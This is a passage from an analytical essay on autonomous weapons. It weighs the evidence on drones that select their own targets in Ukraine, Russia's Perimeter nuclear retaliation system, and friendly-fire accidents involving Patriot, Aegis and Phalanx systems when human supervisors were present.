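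If his account is right, the human was fully off the loop, and the drones had only a boundary and a general instruction to attack. Smith contrasts this with earlier Ukrainian systems that could fly through jamming and finish an attack on their own, but only after a person had picked the target. The boundary was the main pre-set limit on what the drones could attack, as a list of radar signals is for the Harpy. Close to the front, most people in a small area may well be enemy soldiers, so p could be high even with crude software. But it would not be high for a medic, a prisoner or a villager who had refused to leave, and Kokhanovskyy's description includes no way for the drones to tell them apart from the soldiers.

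Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test and, according to Mako, is unlikely to. Officially, the country does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. Mako also says Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. That is hard to reconcile with the final guidance that Ukrainian drone programmers openly describe.

Every account of the test goes back to Kokhanovskyy, so repeated coverage adds little evidence. He makes and supplies drones, which gives him a reason to exaggerate. Manufacturers have done so before. Kronshtadt, a Russian company, promoted drone swarms from 2021, but CSIS found no public evidence that it had ever fielded one. But Kokhanovskyy also contradicted his own government's stated position, something a military supplier has reason to avoid, and told New Scientist that his company had not repeated the trial, which a seller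 would have little reason to volunteer.

The deaths are harder to establish than the launch. The drones sent back no pictures, so the count must come from another observation. A second aircraft or a later patrol could have found two bodies and a burnt truck, but that would not show what the software had detected or why it attacked. Two deaths from ten drones is also a modest result given the promise that everything in the area would die. Some drones may have missed, found nothing, or hit equipment. The test probably took place, but nobody outside the project can say how well the drones selected targets.

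### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small winged Russian attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Seven weeks later The New York Times reported that Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators believed the drone had been choosing its own final target.

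The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) gives Ukraine's account. Operators had sent the drone towards a particular petrol station, and it was to choose its own target on the last stretch. Its developers had trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building near the station before it could choose a target. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news agency report, says the drone crashed into a wall and attributes the deaths to the wreckage, whereas The Insider attributes them to the blast.

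Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the reasons the Ukrainian side gives for calling the drones autonomous. Each supports a somewhat different conclusion.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antenna for an operator's signals | Nobody could steer them or call them off | A drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either |
| About six drones flew together and none transmitted | No crew was watching live video from them | A drone can receive without transmitting |
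| The onboard computer held images of the terrain | The drone could keep to its course by camera | Finding the way is different from choosing a target |
| The code showed which kinds of object the system had learned to attack | The drone could pick out a target such as a propane tank | The description of the code comes from Ukrainian experts |

The missing antenna is strong evidence that the drone had no link by design, rather than having lost one to jamming. The evidence that its software could select a target comes mostly from the code, which investigators could read because nobody had encrypted the computer, a small commercial module made by Nvidia. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own and denied selling them in Russia. Identifying the hardware doesn't show that the drone could select targets, because a general-purpose computer can run many kinds of software.

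Ukrainian officials showed the newspaper's reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. As a party to the war, Ukraine also has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. But its specialists had described these drones before anyone died at the petrol station, so the account was not invented to explain the deaths. The drone news site sUAS News (2026) reported that Ukrainian units shot down AI-equipped Molniyas near Zaporizhzhia in late June. On 1 July, *Дрони "Молнія" почали атакувати об’єкти без антени управління* (BlackSeaNews, 2026) reported that a Molniya without a control antenna had struck a site in Ukraine, and that the radio expert Serhii Beskrestnov, known as Flash, thought it a bad sign. All of these reports rely on Ukrainian sources.

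Whether the drone had full target selection is less clear than the headlines suggest. The operators chose a petrol station as well as what Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, calls "a target category, not a victim." An artillery crew that shells a fuel depot doesn't choose which tank to hit, but few people would say the shell selected its own target. Much depends on how far from the station the software could search for tanks, which the Ukrainian findings, as Meduza and The Insider relay them, do not establish. If it would attack only tanks on the forecourt, it did little more than guide the drone to a place a person had chosen. If it would attack any propane tank along the route, including one behind a family's house, it was choosing targets in the same sense as the Harpy.

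The account also suggests that the drone failed at flying rather than at recognizing targets. It hit a building with people nearby; its software did not mistake three people for propane tanks. A pilot with working video might have steered around the building or turned away on seeing the people, though pilots crash drones too. The strike is therefore evidence that Russia has sent drones with this ability over a city, but it is almost no evidence of how reliably they tell one object from another. Responsibility for the deaths is a separate question.

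Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told The New York Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, similarly reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. But CSIS's April 2026 study of Russian drones had already mentioned civilian casualties from another model, the V2U. Both statements can be true if those people were injured rather than killed, or if nobody could trace their deaths to a particular drone. Drones without links leave few records, so earlier deaths may have gone undocumented.

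### Libya, 2020

In March 2021, the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya described fighting from the previous year, in which forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. According to the panel, these weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

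The panel did not report that a drone had killed someone without an operator's command, although many newspapers interpreted its report that way. It did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 operating autonomously, or explain how it knew which mode the drones were in. The Kargu-2 can also fly under an operator's control, and wreckage from a controlled attack could look much the same. STM's chief executive denied the report, saying that the drone cannot select a target and attack unless an operator presses a button. He had an interest in denying it, and the company had advertised the drone's autonomous abilities.

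The Libya report is the weakest of the three because it goes from what a weapon could do to what it did without evidence connecting the two. In the Bakhmut case, a named person says his own drones carried out the attack. The Zaporizhzhia case is the only one in which someone has examined hardware and code. Mako calls the Bakhmut test potentially the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat, which is right only if the Libya report doesn't count. Excluding that report seems fair given its evidence, but the UN panel did publish it five years earlier.

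### How common is full target selection?

Weapons used in Ukraine commonly guide themselves onto a target in the last part of the flight, but they rarely select the target themselves. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that in 2025 AI helped with recognition, tracking and navigation, but that systems typically did not find, select and engage targets independently. A programmer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by Jack, lists similar uses in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*: automatic tracking, help with navigation, and final guidance onto a target. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline* also describes full autonomy as rare. In August 2026, Meduza reported that both armies still used machine vision at scale only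 to lock onto a target that an operator had already chosen.

The clearest exceptions are two Russian drones, the V2U and the Molniya. CSIS thinks Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon in the V2U. Ukrainian analysts found that intercepted V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them but carried enough computing power to recognise objects. The drones also appeared to choose targets and to use visual markings to stay together. On 3 July 2026, Beskrestnov said that Russia had begun using autonomous Molniyas "en masse" at Zaporizhzhia, according to 24 Канал's *Россияне начали массово применять в Запорожье автономные дроны "Молния" с ИИ* (2026). Ukrainian officials have described the same flights as tests that began in May, and waves of drones over one city could fit either description.

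CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", but later refers to Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. The two statements are compatible because CSIS uses "end-to-end autonomy" to describe a drone that receives a goal and then plans its route, finds the target and decides how to strike. A Molniya that follows a programmed course to a petrol station and picks out a tank falls well short of that. A human may still be off the loop when it selects the tank as its target, which is the decision that matters most to people nearby.

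Whatever happened near Bakhmut, Ukraine is also moving toward weapons that select their own targets. Its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukrainian forces are testing AI systems in occupied Crimea that do this, and Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those attacks. Some projects are still only software. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced it had disrupted a Russian group that was using its Claude models to try to develop a fully autonomous swarm of attack drones. The attempt is evidence of demand for such weapons, but not of their use in the field.

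An army would have a reason to launch drones without operator links even where the radio isn't jammed, because they can save most of the labour a strike now takes. A strike by one small piloted drone typically occupies three to six people, according to CSIS, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack.

Drones that select their own targets can be a small share of all drones used and still be numerous. CSIS estimates that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. If Russia uses 200,000 a month and a thousand of them select their own targets, that is half of one per cent of the total, or more than thirty a day.

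Nobody has a reliable count of attacks by drones that choose their own targets. Ukrainian drone detectors miss the autonomous Molniyas, according to Beskrestnov, and Mako notes that weapons without a link may leave no operator's logs or video, so some attacks will go unrecorded. But investigators who find a wreck with a camera and no antenna may count a drone that was only following a map as one that chose its own target.

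## Can a machine act for leaders who are dead or cut off?

Nuclear retaliation normally needs a living leader to order it. If an enemy killed the leaders and wrecked their communications in the first minutes of a war, hundreds of missiles might survive with nobody able to fire them. Military planners call such an attack a *decapitation strike*. Bruce Blair (2014), a former US missile launch officer who became a critic of nuclear policy, describes declassified American studies that all concluded a small number of Soviet weapons could do this to the United States.

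The purpose of a backup that retaliates anyway is to make such a strike pointless. Suppose the leaders would certainly retaliate if they survived. Let k be the chance that the strike kills or isolates them, and r the chance that the backup then responds. The chance of retaliation is

P = (1 − k) + k × r

The threat of retaliation deters an attacker if the chance of retaliation, multiplied by what the attacker would lose in it, is greater than what the attacker would gain by striking. If a strike has a 90% chance of killing or cutting off the leaders and there is no backup, the chance of retaliation is only 10%, so the loss has to be more than ten times the gain. A backup crew with a 70% chance of firing raises the chance of retaliation to 73%, and a machine that works 90% of the time raises it to 91%. Most of the improvement comes from having a backup at all. Replacing the crew with the machine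 deters only those additional attackers who expect to lose between 1.1 and 1.37 times what they would gain, and nobody can estimate the losses in a nuclear war that precisely.

The case for the machine rests largely on doubts that the crew would retaliate. Once the enemy's missiles have landed, retaliation can't stop them, and an officer may see no reason to kill millions of people on behalf of leaders who are already dead. An automatic system takes that decision away from the officer, but it also removes the last chance for someone to notice a mistake.

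### The Soviet system, condition by condition

Soviet leaders feared an attack that would kill them or cut them off from their forces, but they did not want to give generals launch authority in advance, which Blair calls "anathema" in such a centralised political culture. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Pavel Podvig (2025) reconstructs the procedure they adopted instead.

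In peacetime, Soviet nuclear forces physically could not carry out a launch order. If the early-warning system raised an alarm and the General Staff judged it valid, a duty officer connected the political and military leaders in a conference call. They could then send a *preliminary command* from their portable terminals, the "nuclear suitcases". This command opened the channels for a later launch order without launching anything itself. The General Staff then waited for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Leaders who were still alive could order a launch or decide against one.

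The preliminary command also authorised at least one reserve command post to order the launch if the leaders could not. Four things had to happen before a post could give that order.

| Condition | Who or what establishes it | What could produce it by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Prior activation | The leaders, through the preliminary command | A false alarm, or a decision to activate early in a crisis |
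| Nuclear explosions on Soviet territory | Sensors | One accidental explosion |
| Loss of contact with the leaders and the General Staff's central post | The reserve post | Broken or jammed communications |
| A launch order | The reserve post | A misjudgment by its officers, or a fault in an automatic mode |

Strictly speaking, *Perimeter* is one of the communication systems that would carry this order. Its rockets carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast the launch order directly to missile silos as they fly over the country. Later versions also reach mobile missiles, submarines and bombers. Surviving missiles in silos then launch without any action by their crews, who are therefore off the loop whoever gives the order. "Dead Hand" is a looser name for the whole arrangement, including the reserve post's authority to act alone.

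The third condition does not show whether leaders are dead or only cut off. A drone can circle while it waits for its link to come back, but a reserve post under nuclear attack may not survive a long wait. Yet a president might be alive in a bunker with a broken antenna, trying to arrange a ceasefire.

### Does an officer or a machine decide?

The story of a fully automatic Soviet system reached the public largely through Blair's 1993 New York Times article, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*. He described a Soviet exercise on 13 November 1984, when US intelligence tracked two long-range missiles fired forty minutes apart. He wrote that the system allowed thousands of warheads to launch automatically if the top commanders were dead.

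Blair's source was Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command. *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, by the exiled Russian opposition figure Mikhail Khodorkovsky (2026), reports that Yarynich later clarified that the final decision belonged to people in a protected command post. The automatic part came afterward, when the rockets passed the order to the missiles. An account of Yarynich's career in West Hawaii Today (2012) likewise calls Perimeter "partially automatic" and says it entered combat duty in 1985. According to a Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation summary of a Wired article, the decision belonged to one man in a bunker.

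A Soviet document supports Yarynich's account. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system". Podvig (2006) published the passage in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*. Leaders would have switched on the proposed system in a crisis and notified the enemy. Belyakov would hardly have asked for it if Perimeter, which was already on duty that year, did the same thing.

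Designers also considered a version in which the command rockets, once activated, would launch unless someone sent a stop order within a set time. They abandoned it because they might be unable to stop the process, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026). Like the sentry gun's stop button, the stop order would not have worked if the link was dead.

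The evidence suggests that in Soviet times a duty crew made the final decision on whether to launch, though how much freedom the crew had is unknown. Even so, The Moscow Times (2020) still cited accounts of a system that would trigger launches automatically, in a report on Vladimir Putin's announcement of a hardened command post.

### The bunker in the Urals today

One reserve post, Object 1335, is inside Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), part of a joint investigation with The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, uses procurement records to trace a large expansion between 2018 and 2024. The military bought enough steel for three Eiffel towers and more than 600 kilometres of cable. A Russian colonel cited by The Insider wrote that the site went on combat duty in 2023, after years of trials.

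Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, accepts that Russia upgraded the bunker but rejects the word "reactivated". A chronology of the military unit there, which the Dossier Center found on a poster, indicates that the site never shut down. He also considers a protected command post a normal part of any nuclear force, not a sign of paranoia in Moscow.

The more important new evidence comes from Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who worked on the upgrade. He wrote that the system can now operate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. In the automated mode, a person makes the final decision. In the automatic mode, as Khodorkovsky explains it, leaders must first switch the mode on, but the system needs no further human decision once the programmed conditions are met. Podvig replies that this capability already existed in the 1980s. That seems to conflict with his 2006 comment that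 Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response, unless he meant only the rockets and not the command post that controls them. The existence of an automatic mode doesn't show that leaders intend to use it, and no public evidence establishes which mode Russia would choose in a war.

Podvig doubts that it matters much whether the reserve post relies on an officer or a machine. He asks what difference it would make if a wire replaced an officer deep in a mountain who has orders to turn a key when a red light comes on. An incident from the mid-1970s suggests that it can make a difference. A malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet rocket forces, and all but one recognised the error and did not obey. But those officers were serving in peacetime and had good reason to think that their superiors were alive. An officer who has registered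 nuclear explosions and then silence from Moscow has far less reason to doubt the red light. He might still suspect an error if he noticed that there had been only one explosion, or heard ordinary radio traffic from a city that was supposed to have been destroyed.

### A deterrent that nobody announced

The P in the deterrence formula is the attacker's estimate, so a backup the attacker has never heard of does not change it. The Soviet Union did not explain its retaliation procedures to the United States, so Perimeter was close to useless as a deterrent for the about eight years it was on duty before Blair's article.

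Perimeter may also have been meant to restrain Soviet leaders. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired article in which Yarynich and another participant, Zheleznyakov, said this was its purpose. A leader who believes that retaliation is certain can wait when an alarm comes in, instead of launching at once for fear of losing the chance. This is the best argument for such a backup, and it applies equally to officers in the bunker and to a machine. But it depends on the leaders trusting the backup, and both men had an interest in presenting their work as a safety measure.

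### Delegated authority and sealed letters

The United States dealt with the danger of its leaders being killed or cut off by giving authority to more people. According to Blair, successive presidents allowed senior and mid-grade generals and admirals to launch nuclear weapons under certain conditions. A delegate can consider who attacked, how heavily, and whether the war is already ending. But delegation also means that more people can start a nuclear war by mistake.

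American engineers also built rockets that could broadcast launch orders, much like Perimeter's. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* points out that someone still had to decide to use them. The same is true of the airborne command posts that have replaced them.

Britain relies on letters that each new prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines. Each crew locks its letter in a safe, and the commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. One of the checks for reaching that conclusion, according to the historian Peter Hennessy, is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The prime minister's options are said to include telling the commander to retaliate, hold fire or join an allied navy, or leaving the choice to the commander. When a prime minister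 leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

The prime minister's letter resembles a machine's fallback behaviour, except that another person has to read it and act on it. The commander of a hidden submarine can take days to make sure that London has been destroyed, but people in a bunker under attack cannot. Because nobody else knows what the letter contains, an attacker has to allow for retaliation even if the prime minister has forbidden it.

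### The proposal for an American dead hand

*America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) proposed that the United States use an AI system to detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions made in advance. Lowther and McGiffin, two US deterrence specialists, argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and military AI are shortening the time between detecting an attack and being hit by it. The existing command system may therefore be too slow for a president to consider the decision and transmit an order.

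Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, saw "eerie similarities" between Lowther and McGiffin's proposal and the Soviet system, Perimeter. But the two are designed for different emergencies. Perimeter is for when leaders are dead, and it waits for nuclear explosions. Lowther and McGiffin were worried about a president who is alive but has too little time, so their proposal is more like a ship's gun in automatic mode than like Perimeter. To act before the missiles land, a machine has to rely on warning data.

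O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argues that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue", and there is a strong case for this conclusion. The time pressure comes mainly from the option of *launch on warning*, which means firing land-based missiles before incoming ones destroy them. The United States also keeps missile submarines at sea, where an enemy would struggle to find them, so it can absorb a strike and still retaliate. The submarines need an order, but it does not have to arrive within minutes. This is a reason to have more deputies who can give the order and tougher radios to carry it. An AI system would also have no real nuclear attacks to learn from, so its designers would have to train and test it on simulations.

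Waiting out an attack before retaliating means losing some weapons, and Soviet planners accepted very heavy losses. Podvig cites a document which assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

### The alarm of 26 September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) gives the total as five. The alarm went up the chain of command automatically. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault.

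Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, reported that the alarm was false. The satellite image did not confirm a launch. He also thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, that the United States would not begin one with so few missiles, and that a warning system in service for less than a year might well be wrong. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

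Petrov's second and third reasons depended on knowledge of the world and of the machine's record, which the satellite data did not include. Suppose that a real attack comes on one night in 100,000, that the satellites always detect it, and that they also raise a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Then only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If the chance of an attack rises to one night in 1,000 during a crisis, about half the alarms are real. Suppose also that sensors wrongly report nuclear explosions on one night in ten million. Then even in quiet times, about 99 per cent of reports of explosions are real. These rates are invented, but they show why waiting for explosions is much safer than acting on a warning.

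Podvig thinks the 1983 alarm was less dangerous than suggested by the many accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Several higher command centres would also have assessed the alarm, and the leadership would at most have sent the preliminary command, which would not have led to a launch without explosions. By the same reasoning, even a fully automatic reserve post would not have launched that night, but a machine designed to launch on satellite warning would have. The alarm is therefore strong evidence against automating launch on warning, but much weaker evidence against automating retaliation after an attack.

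An automatic reserve post is most dangerous in a crisis. Its first three conditions are not independent. If they were, and each had a one-in-a-hundred chance of being met by mistake, all three would coincide one time in a million. But a single accidental explosion in Moscow could both register on the sensors and silence the leadership. If the leaders had already sent the preliminary command as a precaution, that explosion would meet the other two conditions. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have treated a lone explosion as an accident and not retaliated. A machine would do the same only if someone had programmed it to.

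He is more worried about automation earlier in the process, where computers already assess the warning data and people may accept the result without question. One of his examples is from January 1978, when the commander of a radar site ran a training programme for a visiting party official without telling his superiors. A simulated Chinese missile attack appeared at every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. An army command centre called off the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

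### What governments have promised

US law treats human control of nuclear launch as a matter of policy. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 states that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The section is worded as what "should" happen, and AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists it under the formal heading "sense of Congress". Because the section concerns AI, it arguably doesn't cover an old-fashioned circuit that checks three conditions and closes a switch. It also assumes a president has made a decision, so it doesn't settle who may act when none has.

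On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that this was the first time China had made this statement, and Dawn noted that the official Chinese summary echoed it. The statement is not a treaty and includes no means of checking compliance. It is broader than the US statute because it covers any kind of machine, but it leaves open whether a leader who switches on an automatic mode during a crisis has kept control of the decision, and a lenient reading would have allowed Belyakov's proposal.

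Britain and France made a firmer commitment in 2022, when they and the United States pledged in a joint paper to keep humans involved in and in control of every action critical to a decision on nuclear use. On most readings, that would rule out a reserve command post that orders a launch automatically, since ordering a launch is a critical action.

Russia did not join that pledge. Since 2020, its published doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies. In 2024 Russia added the mass launch of other air and space weapons. Both clauses allow a launch based on warning alone. Podvig cautions that they may be meant to keep an attacker guessing, since the geography that made the Soviet Union prefer to wait has not changed.

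There has been little new agreement since. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without a consensus document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless suggests that states may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear forces than on other nuclear questions. In November 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent described a broader understanding between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

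## Does a human who could step in make a difference?

Governments that promise to keep a human in control of a weapon assume that the human will sometimes stop it from attacking the wrong target. A fair test would compare how often the same weapon makes such mistakes with and without a supervisor in similar conditions. Armed forces investigate shots that hit the wrong aircraft, but they rarely disclose how long a weapon operated with and without a supervisor, or how often an operator stopped a bad shot. The evidence therefore comes mostly from a few well-documented accidents and from experiments on people who supervise machines.

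### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, days into the US-led invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile hit a British Tornado at about 18,000 feet as the aircraft descended towards its base in Kuwait. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry.

The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals much as the Harpy does. The crew's display showed the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004),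 a US military news release published by DVIDS, reports that a US investigation concluded they had acted in "perceived self-defense".

The crew could have held fire, but they had little information that gave them reason to. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, so a jet coming in to land could also fit them. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace.

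Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But a crew that waits may die if the missile is real. The Army had trained these soldiers "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.

In The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and long-standing critic of the Patriot, argues that the jet's speed should have shown that it was not a missile. He says the only anti-radiation missile in the area flew at about twice the speed of sound, while the Tornado was flying below the speed of sound. Postol also infers that the battery's data recorder was off, which is not in the British summary. His point about speed is stronger, and it fits the inquiry's finding that the criteria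 were too broad. An operator could also have checked the speed, but only if he had learned to doubt the symbol on the screen.

### An order to get ready

Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot took it for an enemy radar and fired a missile at the battery, but no one was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

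By then the Army had added a safeguard. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), commanders left batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army Research Laboratory's work on the accidents, writes that radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but he either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor approached the place where the missile should have been, it turned on its seeker and found the F/A-18.

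US Central Command gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said a battery mistook the jet for a missile and alerted a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery reported a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. The reports made all three crews "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two launches.

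The accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire, but they are easier to reconcile on what the radars detected. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, explains that Patriot radars close together and tracking the same aircraft could generate false missile tracks. That would explain why several crews mistook a jet for a missile. Agreement among three posts is good evidence only if they can be wrong for different reasons, and these posts were probably all affected by the same interference.

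Neither account gives the time available for the decision. If Hawley is right, more time might not have helped the director, who did not realise he was deciding to fire. The safeguard was meant to put a human back in the loop, but it worked only if that human remembered which mode the batteries were in.

### Two in eleven, or two in 41,000

The US Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war and judged the missile defence "a substantial success". Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths.

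Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, and Patriots shot down two of the aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. Patriots engaged only eleven targets in total, so nearly one in five was a friendly aircraft. The two rates differ so much because friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. If the software wrongly flagged only one sortie in 10,000, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and an operator who approved every launch would be wrong almost a third of the time.

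The board found that the system's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It considered this suitable for heavy missile attacks but not for a war with few missiles and many aircraft. It also criticised the IFF system, which had performed badly in many exercises, and the weak links between air-defence units. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to allow this. The board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

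These recommendations imply that having a person at the console was not enough, since the Patriot already had one. But accident reports leave out the occasions when people did prevent a mistake, and nobody knows how many friendly aircraft those interventions saved. The Register quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter with a Patriot unit, who watched a technician from the manufacturer run into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!" while the operators stared at their screens.

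Tighter human control can also create risks. After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that crews facing a ballistic missile often have too little time to ask. By luck, the restriction did no harm, because Iraq fired no more missiles that the Patriots needed to intercept.

### When people make the mistake

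On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They had about four minutes between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. That was several times as long as the Tornado's attackers had, but the Vincennes crew was also dealing with reports of Iranian speedboats.

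The ship's Aegis system had the correct altitude and showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, like an attacking aircraft. The official investigation blamed human error, including stress. Congress and the Navy also pointed to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misread the evidence as confirming it. *Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on the design. Aegis did not display how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitudes in their heads or on paper. An engineer with combat experience had argued unsuccessfully for such a display in the 1970s.

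Another possible explanation is that Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number, and the old number went to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone asking about the old number would have heard that the aircraft was descending, which was true of the Navy aircraft. Or someone may have mistaken the decreasing distance to the airliner for its altitude. A better display could have prevented either mistake, but it would not have shown that the airliner was full of passengers.

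A fully automatic Aegis would not have confused climbing with descending. Whether it would have held fire depends on the rules the crew had given it, which might not have included a test for climbing. The disaster is evidence that people can make a wrong decision from good data, but it doesn't show that the machine would have made a better one.

Two accidents with the Phalanx gun make a closer comparison, because the gun fired automatically in one and on an officer's order in the other. On 25 February 1991, USS Jarrett's gun was in automatic mode off Kuwait when the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that confuses missiles. The gun fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri, two or three miles away. The US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* reports an estimated four hits and no casualties, and describes a malfunction. The gun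 may instead have worked as designed, since a radar-guided gun, like a missile, can mistake chaff for a target.

The Pentagon places the burst during a real Iraqi missile attack, but The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it during a false alarm later that day, after the crew of a British ship saw smoke on the coast. If the article is right, people had mistakenly reported a missile before the gun fired in error.

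On 4 June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri was supposed to fire its Phalanx at a target towed by an American A-6 attack aircraft. The ship shot down the aircraft instead, and both crew members ejected and survived. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that a mechanical fault was suspected at first. But a Japanese investigation found that the gunnery officer had ordered fire too early, before confirming the plane's position, and that the captain had failed to notice, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996).

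In December 2024, USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, but nobody died. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) describes this as a misidentification, the same kind of error the crew of Vincennes made 36 years earlier with older technology.

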